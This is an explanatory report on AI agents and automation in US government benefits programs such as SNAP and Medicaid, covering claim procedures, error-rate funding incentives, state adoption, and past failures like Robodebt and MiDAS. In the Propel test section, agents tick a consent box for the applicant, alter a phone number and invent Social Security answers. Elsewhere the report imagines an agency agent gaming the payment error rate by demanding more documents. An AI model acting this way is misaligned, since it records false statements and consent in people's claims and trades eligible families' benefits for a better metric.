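# Standards for AI agents in government benefits: what they should cover and how they could be enforced

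## What are benefits agents, and how does a benefits claim work?

Government benefits are payments and services that people can claim if they meet set conditions, such as having a low income or a disability. Two of the largest programs in the United States are the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps households buy food, and Medicaid, which covers health care. States run both under federal rules, which for SNAP come from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). A person who wants either benefit normally has to apply, prove that they meet the program's conditions, and prove it again at intervals. People now use AI agents to apply, and agencies use them to answer applicants and help staff with claims.

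### Whose agent, and what kind

An AI agent is software built on a language model that can take actions, such as filling in a form or changing a record, with some independence. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) borrows a scheme with four dimensions. Autonomy is how far the software acts without step-by-step direction. Efficacy is whether it can change anything outside the conversation, for instance through a web browser or a database. Goal complexity is how long a chain of subtasks it can plan and complete, and generality is the range of work it can do. All four are matters of degree, so the definition has no sharp boundary. A chatbot that only explains SNAP's income limit has almost no efficacy, but with a browser and the applicant's pay stubs it could fill in the form. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz,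 Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes ordinary consumer chatbots, since most can search the web. The narrower definition suits benefits better because an agent that acts can alter a claim directly, though a chatbot's wrong answer can still discourage someone from applying.

Agencies have for decades used rule-based programs, which apply fixed conditions written by programmers, and scoring programs, which use past cases to compute a number such as a probability of fraud. Either can have high efficacy (a few lines of code can stop a payment) and no generality. A rule-based program gives the same result for the same inputs, and an auditor can trace the rule behind it. A language model can interpret a photographed pay stub or a rambling letter, which most older programs can't, but its output can change with the wording of a question and can be false even when it reads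 well.

It also matters whom the agent works for. An applicant's agent works for the person making the claim and is usually a consumer product that the agency neither bought nor approved. *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*, by Propel, a company that builds software for people on SNAP, describes trials of two such products, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, on state application websites. An agency's agent belongs to the benefits agency or its contractor. Some of these systems deal with applicants. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes state chatbots that answer Medicaid questions, which would become agents in the strict sense once a state let them open a case or book an interview. Others assist caseworkers, the officials who gather the evidence on a claim and decide it. Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits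 administration with AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Code for America and the AI developer Anthropic are building tools to help benefits staff answer policy questions, review documents and draft letters.

Agencies and applicants want different things, even when everyone behaves well. Propel's *Benefits navigation and the potential of AI* says that an agency has to hold down its costs, collect proof and follow prescribed procedure, while an applicant wants to get the full benefit and keep it with as little trouble as possible. An agent can serve one side's aims well and be of little use for the other's.

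### One claim, from filing to renewal

Propel's test used an invented applicant, Jane Smith, who is single, lives alone, has no income and pays $1,000 a month in rent out of savings. Propel never submitted her application, but her case can illustrate how a real one is processed. The procedure below follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *Office operations and application processing* (2018).

**Filing.** Smith can file with only her name, address and signature. This sets the filing date, from which the state has 30 days to process the claim. Under the rules summarized in the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Regulatory Basis for Interviews*, the state has only seven days to get benefits to a household that qualifies for expedited service. If Smith is eligible, her benefits run from the filing date, with the first month reduced in proportion. If her full benefit were $240 a month, filing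 on the 11th of a 30-day month instead of the 1st would cost her $80. The New Mexico Administrative Code requires staff to tell people that the filing date affects the amount. An applicant's agent that gathers every document before filing therefore reduces the benefits an eligible user receives.

The signature is harder to handle. An adult in the household or an authorized representative must sign, and clicking a "Submit" button can count as a signature. The state's system must record what the signer agreed to and guard against impersonation. In Propel's test, both agents ticked the box confirming that the applicant had read the state's Statement of Understanding. On a real claim, that click would record consent the applicant may never have given.

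**Interview.** An eligibility worker must then interview Smith or her representative, in person or by telephone. The worker must resolve anything unclear or incomplete on the form and explain Smith's rights and duties. If Smith misses the interview, the state must notify her, but she has to reschedule it herself. She gets a second interview if she contacts the state within the 30 days. An applicant's agent could track the date, go over likely questions and point out options that the paperwork omits. A legal aid expert who tried a Propel tool on a missed-interview notice saw that the notice had instructions to call but didn't mention the right to request an in-person interview, which can be the better choice when the call center has a long backlog.

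Mistakes made at filing cause problems at this stage. The phone number in Propel's prompt had one digit too many, and both agents cut it to ten digits and continued. On a real claim, the caseworker would have called a stranger. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits* also asks whether agencies should use voice agents to conduct eligibility interviews, and treats much of this as technically feasible. If a voice agent misheard an answer, it would record the error as Smith's own statement.

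**Verification.** Smith must back up her statements with documents, and the state must give her at least ten days to do so. It has to accept any document that reasonably establishes her identity and help her obtain proof if she cooperates. Her own agent could find and upload the papers, or detect, as Claude did in the test, that a bank statement contradicts the form. An agency's agent could sort incoming documents and flag what is missing. Federal rules require the state to deny a household immediately if it *refuses* to cooperate, but to help it if it has merely *failed* to. An agency's agent that labeled silence as refusal would therefore turn a late bank statement into an immediate denial.

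**Decision.** The caseworker decides whether Smith qualifies and for how much, perhaps with software that pulls figures from her documents or searches the policy manual. An agent's earlier guesses can lead to a wrong decision at this stage. The prompt in Propel's test gave no Social Security number; ChatGPT wrote on the form that the applicant had none, and Claude wrote that she had applied for one. A person who fails to provide a number gets no SNAP benefits. If an error gives Smith too much money, the state can claim it back and pass her details to private collection agencies.

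**Notice and appeal.** The state notifies Smith of its decision in a letter, which the agency's agent may well have drafted. If the letter gives the wrong reason for a denial, she will try to fix the wrong problem. Her own agent could put the letter into plain language. If she disagrees with the decision, she can ask for what SNAP calls a "fair hearing." Propel's essay on navigation says the phrase alone intimidates some people, who may not know that they can attend by phone and bring someone along, or that the agency often corrects the problem before the hearing. Her agent could explain this and draft the request. But if it wrongly told her the denial was correct, she might not appeal and could lose the whole benefit, and the agency's files would not show why.

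**Renewal.** Approval lasts for a fixed period, after which Smith must show that she still qualifies, which is called recertification. Before then, she may have to report changes such as a new job. An agent could track the deadlines, or even monitor payroll data and report changes itself. If Smith misses a renewal, she loses the benefit even if she is as poor as before. A report sent before a new job has paid anything can put the wrong income on her record.

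### Administrative burden

Scholars of public administration call the effort of claiming benefits administrative burden. Schmitz and colleagues use a 2015 typology by Moynihan, Herd and Harvey to identify which abilities of agents might reduce it. Learning costs are the work of finding out that a program exists, whether one qualifies and what the rules mean. Agents can reduce this work by summarizing long regulations, checking a person's facts against the conditions and watching for benefits the person doesn't know about. Compliance costs are the work of dealing with forms, confusing portals, documents and deadlines. Agents can help with these by operating a browser, reading and attaching files, and running tasks on a schedule. Psychological costs are the strain of explaining the same troubles to one official after another, not knowing where the claim stands, and dealing with contact that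 feels dehumanizing. An agent with a memory can keep the history of the case, check for updates and make follow-up calls.

Schmitz and colleagues mapped the burdens the technology could relieve, but did not measure whether it relieves them. There is some reason to doubt that it will do much for psychological costs. Propel acknowledges in its essay that technology has helped less with these than with other burdens, given how much a relationship with another person can achieve. Agents also create new work, because somebody has to check what they typed, and the person best placed to do so is the applicant who wanted help with the form.

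### How SNAP counts mistakes

The best-known measure of accuracy in SNAP is the payment error rate, the share of benefit dollars that states pay wrongly. It adds overpayments and underpayments together. USDA (2026) put the national rate at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion. The rate does not measure fraud, as the USDA Food and Nutrition Service noted in *USDA Releases Annual SNAP Payment Error Rates for FY 2024* (2025), although it is often mistaken for a fraud rate.

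The rate covers only households that received benefits, so it leaves out families that a state wrongly turns away. A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), covers denials, terminations and suspensions. The latest national figure, in USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025), is 43.81% for fiscal year 2024, with states ranging from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia. A case counts as an error if the notice was unclear or late, even when the household was ineligible, so this figure is not the share of denials that were wrong. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the 2023 figure of 44.5% and reports that the decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases.

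Funding is closely tied to only one of the two measures, the payment error rate. Under H.R.1, the 2025 tax and spending law, states with high payment error rates must start to pay part of the cost of benefits. If developers tuned an agency's agent to lower that rate, it might learn to ask everyone for one more document. This would prevent some overpayments, but the rate would not count the families who gave up because of the extra request.

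Losing a benefit in this way is called a procedural denial. The state refuses or ends the benefit because of missing paperwork or a missed step, without having found the person ineligible. Procedural denials are common. *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, by Cook, Cox and East for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, examined one state's SNAP records from 2011 to 2022. The state denied 63% of new applicants, 56% of them on procedural grounds, or about 35% of all applicants. At recertification it denied 40%, and 81% of those denials were procedural. Most participants with no earnings in the previous year were presumably still eligible, but the state cut off 39% of them. One state's figures can't represent the whole country, but neither official measure would reveal the pattern. If a household misses a deadline and the state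 sends the right letter on the right day, the CAPER counts the denial as correct, however poor the household is.

Medicaid is the largest case. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress paid states extra to keep people enrolled, and in April 2023 states began checking everyone's eligibility again. In *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, Tolbert and Corallo (2024) counted over 25 million people who lost coverage, 69% of them for procedural reasons, which is the source of the widely quoted figure of 17 million. *Medicaid and Children’s Health Insurance*, a 2025 report by Congress's audit office, GAO, uses later data and gives 26.8 million disenrollments from Medicaid and the related children's program, about 70% of them (some 19 million) procedural. Neither procedural figure is a count of wrongful losses, because both include an unknown number of people who no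 longer qualified and never returned the form. GAO also found that over 60% of successful renewals needed nothing from the enrollee, because the state confirmed eligibility from data it could already obtain. This matters for agent design because the simplest way to help is sometimes to use existing data instead of sending a form.

### What a standard is

A standard is a published set of requirements precise enough for an outsider to check whether a system meets them. One such requirement might be that an agent must not enter any answer affecting eligibility unless the applicant has supplied or confirmed it. If a legislature enacts this requirement, it is a law, and a court or regulator can act on a breach. If an agency only recommends it, it is a guideline, which developers are free to ignore. If a company adopts it for its own agent, it is a product policy, which the company can change whenever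 it chooses. It becomes a standard when someone defines which answers affect eligibility and what counts as confirming them, describes a test, and publishes the result for every developer to use. Compliance is usually voluntary at first, but a law, contract or funding condition can make it compulsory.

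## Who is using AI agents in benefits, and how fast is use growing?

At the end of 2026, most of the AI in US benefits offices answers questions or flags cases for staff to check, and very little of it acts on a claim. Consumer agents can take actions for their users, and millions of people set one up in the autumn of 2026. Some applicants may therefore have more capable software than the caseworkers who handle their claims.

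### What agencies run

Michigan's system is the best documented of those that flag cases. The state's health department uses the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant, or MiCARA, to check SNAP cases for errors before staff approve them. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that MiCARA combines AI with rule-based checks and that an eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. MiCARA runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications, according to News From The States' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The department has also used separate software for several years to read pay stubs and other documents into its records.

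Within three months, MiCARA reviewed 17,500 cases and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, according to figures Blake takes from the news site Proof News and a state official. That is less than $9 per case, and the true amount may be lower because the state has not disclosed how often the flags are wrong. The official, David Knezek, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool would let the department scan every case and target those "most likely for fraud." But most payment errors are honest mistakes, and a caseworker who reads "possible fraud" may treat a family differently from one who reads "pay stub doesn't match the form."

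Nevada and West Virginia have each bought a program from the analytics company SAS that only flags SNAP cases for staff to review. Nevada paid about $1 million. Each month the program gives cases a risk score, and staff start with those where an error is most likely and would cost the most. SAS reports that Nevada caseworkers following up the scores found $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months. Nevada says the system has not caused any wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia paid nearly $900,000 and expects the program to be fully running by early 2027.

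Accounts of Florida's system differ. Axios describes an AI system to check a user's SNAP eligibility, while Blake describes $4 million for machine learning to reduce the state's error rate. If applicants used the eligibility checker themselves, it would answer their questions, whereas a tool for finding errors would flag cases for staff. Lawmakers have approved the money, but that doesn't yet mean there is a working system.

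The United Kingdom is testing an approach similar to Nevada's. Its Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is trialling a model that picks claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people with low incomes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department has promised staff will make all the decisions, and that researchers warn the model could disadvantage some claimants. The department's promise covers only part of the risk, because a claimant whom the model picks still has to find the documents and wait for the result, even if the official then decides correctly.

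Other tools answer questions, including the state Medicaid chatbots and the SNAP Policy Navigator, from Code for America and Anthropic, which helps staff with program rules. The two organizations' work for benefits offices also includes drafting letters. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maryland has contracted with Anthropic for an assistant that will help residents apply for SNAP, Medicaid and other programs, and help caseworkers verify documents. State staff process more than 150,000 documents a month by hand.

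New Hampshire's project is harder to classify. The state is working with Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. Gemini would count as an agent if it writes people's answers into the claim, rather than only asking the questions as a chatbot would.

Most systems that would clearly take actions are still proposals. Code for America's *The Future of Government Services in an AI-Powered World* describes software that could pre-fill renewal forms and send flagged cases to supervisors. Alaska is considering an agent for its state portal that would complete whole transactions for residents, including eligibility checks, according to *Beyond Generation* (2026), a report from NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. Abu Dhabi's ambitions are larger but less specific. Al Hammadi's *How Agentic AI could reshape government services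 in Abu Dhabi* quotes partners at the consultancy Deloitte who think the emirate could become the world's first "AI-native government," with agents that work across departments. Deloitte has presented agents built for the government's shared digital platform, so this prediction partly reflects a supplier's hopes. Its examples, such as procurement and regulatory compliance, also differ considerably from benefits claims.

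### Consumer agents

Meta's agent, Muse, spread much faster than any of these. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said on October 21, 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September for its more expensive plans, and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI's total of 1.2 billion weekly users, from late September, covers all its products, so it can't be used to estimate how many people use Dots.

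People with accounts may not use them regularly, and these totals don't measure how many have used an agent on a benefits website. Many people on SNAP may also be unable to afford Dots. Still, if one in a hundred Muse account holders used it for a benefits claim, that would be 100,000 people, enough to matter to agencies even before any surge in applications. Muse didn't need approval from any benefits agency before people could use it this way.

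### The money behind adoption

States are buying error-finding tools largely because H.R.1 (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 119–21*, 2025) has made errors expensive. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but under section 10105 of the law, each state's share will depend on its payment error rate starting in fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. The table applies the law's four bands to a state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year. The last column uses the 2025 error rates from *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026), an analysis for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which opposes the change.

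| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | Yearly bill on $2 billion of benefits | States in the band, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 | 9 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $100 million | 6 |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $200 million | 16 |
| 10% or more | 15% | $300 million | 19 |

The share applies to all the benefits a state issues, including those it pays correctly. The $2 billion state would owe $100 million at an error rate of 7.9% and $200 million at 8.0%. That difference of 0.1 percentage points represents $2 million in wrong payments, so at the edge of a band each extra dollar of error costs the state $50.

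For the first year, a state can choose its rate from 2025 or 2026. After that, the law uses the rate from three years earlier. It also delays the charge for states with rates of about 13.33% or more. In 2025, six of the 19 states in the top band had rates that high. New Jersey would have qualified for the delay at its 2024 rate of 14.33%, but it cut the rate to 6.86% in 2025, and Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that it may now owe about $100 million.

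The software costs little compared with what a state could owe. SAS puts Nevada's potential bill at $52 million, which would be 5% of about $1 billion a year in benefits. Nevada's error rate was 6.22% in 2025, so to owe nothing it must cut the rate by just over 0.22 points, to below 6%. The $130,000 in monthly overpayments that caseworkers found would come to about 0.15% of benefits if they kept it up all year and every dollar counted toward the official rate. That alone wouldn't be enough. But a $1 million program is worth buying even if it has only a one-in-fifty chance of getting the state under 6%. A state can rationally buy a tool that probably won't work, which is a reason not to treat purchases as evidence of quality.

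Michigan has more at stake. It is spending $37.5 million to reduce its SNAP payment error rate (McClallen, 2026, *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*) and faces a bill of about $300 million. Its 2025 rate of 9.89% was 0.11 percentage points below the top band, where it would owe about $450 million for the same benefits.

The law also makes it harder to reduce errors by hiring. Until the end of September 2026, the federal government paid half of each state's costs of running SNAP. It now pays a quarter, so the state's share of a caseworker's salary has risen by half. The cut also raises what states pay for software, and USDA has told them that it applies even to technology plans the department had already approved. The bigger difference between hiring and software is time. Bergh and Rosenbaum note that new eligibility workers often need a year or more to become proficient.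 Replacing a state's main computer system can take several years, but Nevada got its first results from SAS in two months, presumably because the program scores data the state already holds.

New SNAP rules are also creating more work for agencies. H.R.1 applies the program's work requirement to people up to the age of 65 unless they qualify for an exemption, for instance because they are pregnant or care for a child under 14, and agencies have to check each exemption. Joy Bivens, a deputy administrator in Franklin County, Ohio, told members of Congress that counties had to process many more cases by hand because the state could not quickly build the new rules into its benefits system, Agri-Pulse reports. Her county has about 300 SNAP case managers. Allison Buffett of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Axios that states are using AI for some of the tasks that stricter work rules and more frequent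 eligibility checks create.

On December 6, 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees presented a farm bill that would delay the state share until fiscal year 2030, according to Higham (2026), in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*. The bill has not passed. Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes any delay, arguing that it would let high-error states keep charging federal taxpayers for improper benefits. A delay might do little to slow the purchases, because if the bill keeps the three-year rule, the charge for 2030 will depend on errors in fiscal year 2027, which has already begun.

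### How the error rate can fall while wrongful denials rise

*The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) explains how officials calculate the error rate. Reviewers check a sample of households that receive SNAP. If the state paid a household too much or too little by more than a set amount ($58 in fiscal year 2026), the difference counts as error. The sample does not include households that the state wrongly rejected.

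In a hypothetical example, a state pays 10,000 households $200 each a month, or $2 million in all, and pays $164,000 (8.2%) of that wrongly. A tool flags 1,000 of the households, and staff ask each of them for one more document. Of the 100 flagged households that are ineligible, 60 drop out. The other 900 flagged households are eligible and correctly paid, but 90 of them miss the deadline and lose their benefits.

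Wrong payments fall by $12,000, to $152,000, and total payments fall by $30,000, to $1.97 million. The error rate is now 7.7%, which puts the state in a lower band and, if the whole state follows the same pattern, halves its share of the cost. But 90 eligible households have lost their food assistance, more than the number of ineligible ones. If those eligible households had kept it, the error rate would have been 7.6%, so the harm to them barely affects the rate.

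In other cases the state gains directly when an eligible family leaves. Suppose a parent qualifies for SNAP, but her hours change every week and the state overpays her by $70. That $70 counts as an error. If she gives up after a third request for pay stubs, it drops out of the calculation. Software trained to predict payment errors will flag people like her, so she'll get more requests than someone on a fixed pension. The error rate also gives staff a reason to insist on paperwork, because a procedural mistake can sometimes make an otherwise eligible household's entire benefit count as an error.

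Developers could use the same software to find underpayments, or families about to lose benefits over a missing form, but states have a stronger financial incentive to find overpayments. In 2025, overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points of the national payment error rate and underpayments only 1.33, and states face no comparable penalty for wrongful denials. The results Michigan and Nevada have published so far are dollar amounts of payment error found. A count of eligible people who lost benefits after the software flagged their cases would be more useful for judging the tools.

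SNAP participation has fallen by more than 4.5 million people since H.R.1 passed, by Bergh and Rosenbaum's count, and they say some states have tried to cut errors partly by making the program harder to access. In October 2026 the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* argued that the drop is too large for the law's new eligibility limits to explain, and that many children, older people and disabled people are losing SNAP as well. These losses are consistent with an incentive to cut errors by restricting access, but they don't show that AI is responsible. An agency can demand another document without any software, and the best-known tools are too new and too few to account for a decline of that size.

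The official error rate also won't show whether a tool has helped. Bauer and Schanzenbach put the average standard error of a state's annual rate at about 1.1 percentage points, because the samples are small. In 2023, federal reviewers examined 155 cases in Delaware and 428 in Wisconsin. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a change from one year to the next has to exceed about three points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. New Jersey's fall of more than seven points exceeds that threshold. If a tool cut the error rate by one point, the measured change would usually be too small to distinguish from chance. Chance could also easily make it look as though a useless tool had saved a state $100 million.

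### Is adoption fast or slow?

Critics say that states are using these systems before anyone has checked them. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states spending millions of dollars on untested AI. Federal guidance from February 2025 requires a state to get approval before it uses machine learning in SNAP eligibility work. Four months after Knezek told senators that Michigan's tool was running, the ACLU of Michigan asked the state for records showing whether it had sought that approval, in *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026). The letter doesn't establish that Michigan broke the rule, but the group had to file a public records request to find out. The department says it informs applicants about "data matching and review processes," a phrase that few people would take to mean AI.

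National counts also point to rapid growth. Yoo and colleagues cite 3,611 uses of AI that federal agencies reported for 2025, and an audit of 11 agencies that found their AI uses nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024. These counts are a weak guide to AI use in benefits, because a tool that summarizes meetings and one that scores claimants each count as one use.

Surveys of state technology officials suggest slower adoption. NASCIO reports that 90% of states had begun generative AI pilots in 2025, but only eight states said they had any agentic tools in production, for any purpose. Three-quarters of state chief information officers had serious concerns about using generative AI in direct services to the public. NASCIO expects states to add abilities to existing tools gradually and to try agents on internal work first. It also found that 88% of states had AI policies, security rules or ethics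 requirements.

In *DWP's approach to innovation* (October 2026), the UK's National Audit Office found that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tests new methods in pilots before expanding them but applies good practice inconsistently. The auditors saw signs of better service and productivity, including from AI that helps keep child maintenance payments going.

Both sides have reasonable arguments, partly because they count different things. Agencies have been slow to adopt agents that act, but quicker to adopt scoring and review tools. Counting the agencies that use those tools understates how many people they affect. Nevada is a single customer, but SAS says its software analyzes every active SNAP case in the state. Most states have general AI policies, but these are a poor substitute for rules about benefits. They don't usually settle how many false flags are acceptable or what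 to tell a claimant whose case the software flagged. More specific rules are possible, and Japan has some for the agents its officials use.

Slow adoption gives agencies time to write such rules, but Muse and Dots can reach benefits websites as soon as a user sends them there. Gradual change also makes it harder to tell when an agency has started using an agent because, as NASCIO observes, sometimes the tool stays the same and only its responsibilities grow. For example, Michigan could one day let MiCARA send out a document request whenever it finds a mismatch. Software that used to flag cases would then be acting on them, but a rule that applied only at the time of purchase would not cover the change because the state would have bought nothing new.

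## What went wrong when benefits were automated before?

When software acts on cases instead of only flagging them, a wrong flag can become a debt or a cut in care before any official has considered the case. Several governments learned this long before language models, from automated systems that did little more than arithmetic. Courts and public inquiries have examined those systems in far more detail than anyone has yet examined an AI benefits agent.

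### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid social security benefits. People on benefits reported their earnings each fortnight, and the tax office had a figure for their earnings over the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the system asked the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they couldn't, or didn't reply, the government demanded repayment.

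Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses their job and spends the next 13 on benefit, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging treats their A$26,000 income for the year as A$1,000 in every fortnight. If, for illustration, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, someone earning A$1,000 would be due only A$50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, even though the person owes nothing.

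The average is also wrong for the half of the year when the person worked, when it is A$1,000 too low, but this doesn't offset the other error because the person wasn't claiming then. A better formula couldn't have fixed the method, because a yearly total of A$26,000 fits both this honest claimant and someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while on benefit. Telling them apart requires payslips or bank records. Averaging was particularly unreliable for students, since the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to an article on the policy site Austaxpolicy by someone who wrote an expert report on the scheme.

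The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court's decision in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Some of the people in that lawsuit had been overpaid. About 202,000 of its 648,000 members got no money from the settlement because officials had eventually calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and similar records. The data match was a fair reason to check whether someone had been overpaid, but the government caused harm by treating it as proof of a debt.

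Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before the system started, that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the system in 2017 and concluded that it was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The system kept producing debts based on averaging even as tribunals rejected them one case at a time. It stopped only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke the law.

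The government withdrew the debts, promised refunds and paid A$112 million in 2021 to settle the lawsuit. The judge who approved that settlement thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. A second settlement, approved in June 2026, provided up to A$548.5 million more. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia judge expected the last individually assessed claims to be paid by July 2028, 13 years after the system began. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

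### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Five claimants later sued over it, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in its opinions in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS compared the benefits people claimed with the wages their employers reported each quarter. If an employer hadn't listed wages by week, the court noted, the program spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, the same mistake as Robodebt on a smaller scale.

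A mismatch triggered a questionnaire, which claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. MiDAS treated a failure to answer as intentional fraud. It also found fraud whenever a claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if she indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information, because the program couldn't judge intent. It then sent notices demanding the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days and didn't pay, the state took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

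Patti Jo Cahoo had been off benefits for ten months when Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency posted a questionnaire to her online account. She didn't answer it, and a year later she owed $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. An employee had opened her fraud case, so the process wasn't wholly automatic, but the agency's staff used the same decision rules as its automated system. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes other claimants who lost homes to foreclosure or went bankrupt.

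The best figures on accuracy come from the state's own review, reported in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made by itself, and 44% of another 22,589 that the program had flagged and passed to an investigator. The widely quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review of 22,427 computer-decided cases (Associated Press, 2017). Involving an investigator seems to have roughly halved the failure rate, unless investigators simply got the stronger cases, but 44% is still very high. The agency maintained that in most of the reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. If so, MiDAS often identified real overpayments but wrongly labeled them fraud, and most of what claimants were billed depended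 on that label.

Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest that MiDAS often accused people of fraud without all the information it needed, because of a fault in importing data. According to the newspaper's story in Government Technology, officials should have known about the fault more than a year before they stopped the automatic decisions. They stopped them in August 2015, after 22 months, when staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often. In November 2015, the US Department of Labor found that the automatic decisions had broken federal rules.

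The state refunded more than $20.8 million. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a settlement that bound the state not to resume automatic fraud decisions. Michigan law now forbids the agency to find fraud solely because a computer detected a discrepancy. A separate class action, *Bauserman*, ended in January 2024 with $20 million for about 3,200 people after nearly nine years of litigation, Bridge Michigan (2024) reported.

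Cahoo and her fellow claimants did less well. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the two agency supervisors still in the case. According to FindLaw's copy of *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the court reasoned that the remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and that no earlier case clearly made such a procedure unlawful. The court did not decide whether the notices met constitutional requirements. Four claimants then settled with the contractors for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Lawsuits can win refunds, but they are a slow and uncertain way to find out whether a notice was good enough.

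### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to select applications for childcare allowance that officials would check manually. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Parents under suspicion had to produce years of paperwork, and many never learned what they had supposedly done wrong. If a signature was missing, or a parent couldn't show that she had paid her own small share of the childcare bill, officials could reclaim the whole year's allowance. Over several years, this often came to tens of thousands of euros.

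Tens of thousands of families suffered. The national ombudsman criticized the tax authority's conduct in 2017, and journalists, members of parliament and the families' lawyers spent years extracting documents. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair as an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state promised at least €30,000 to each recognized victim and has been compensating them for years.

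The algorithm was only part of the problem. People set the harsh repayment rule, and the authority was pursuing families as suspected fraudsters before it had the model. But the model determined who was subject to that rule most often. Rystrøm and colleagues observe that studies of the Dutch and Michigan failures often criticize agencies for focusing on the decision itself and neglecting the steps before and after it. The UK has promised that staff will decide every claim its risk model selects. That promise would not have protected the Dutch parents, because staff made the decisions there too.

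### Disability care in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities who live at home a yearly Medicaid budget for their care. In July 2011 it changed the formula behind those budgets, and many fell. Letters to recipients gave the new amount but no explanation, according to a case summary on the legal research site midpage. The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that about 4,000 people were affected, that some cuts reached 40%, and that the state called the formula a trade secret.

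They sued in January 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and won an order restoring the earlier level of services. In March 2016 a federal judge held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights," as quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, represented the plaintiffs. Under the settlement, people can copy their own assessments, including the assessor's scoring booklet, and the state must explain budget changes and set a written standard for granting a larger budget.

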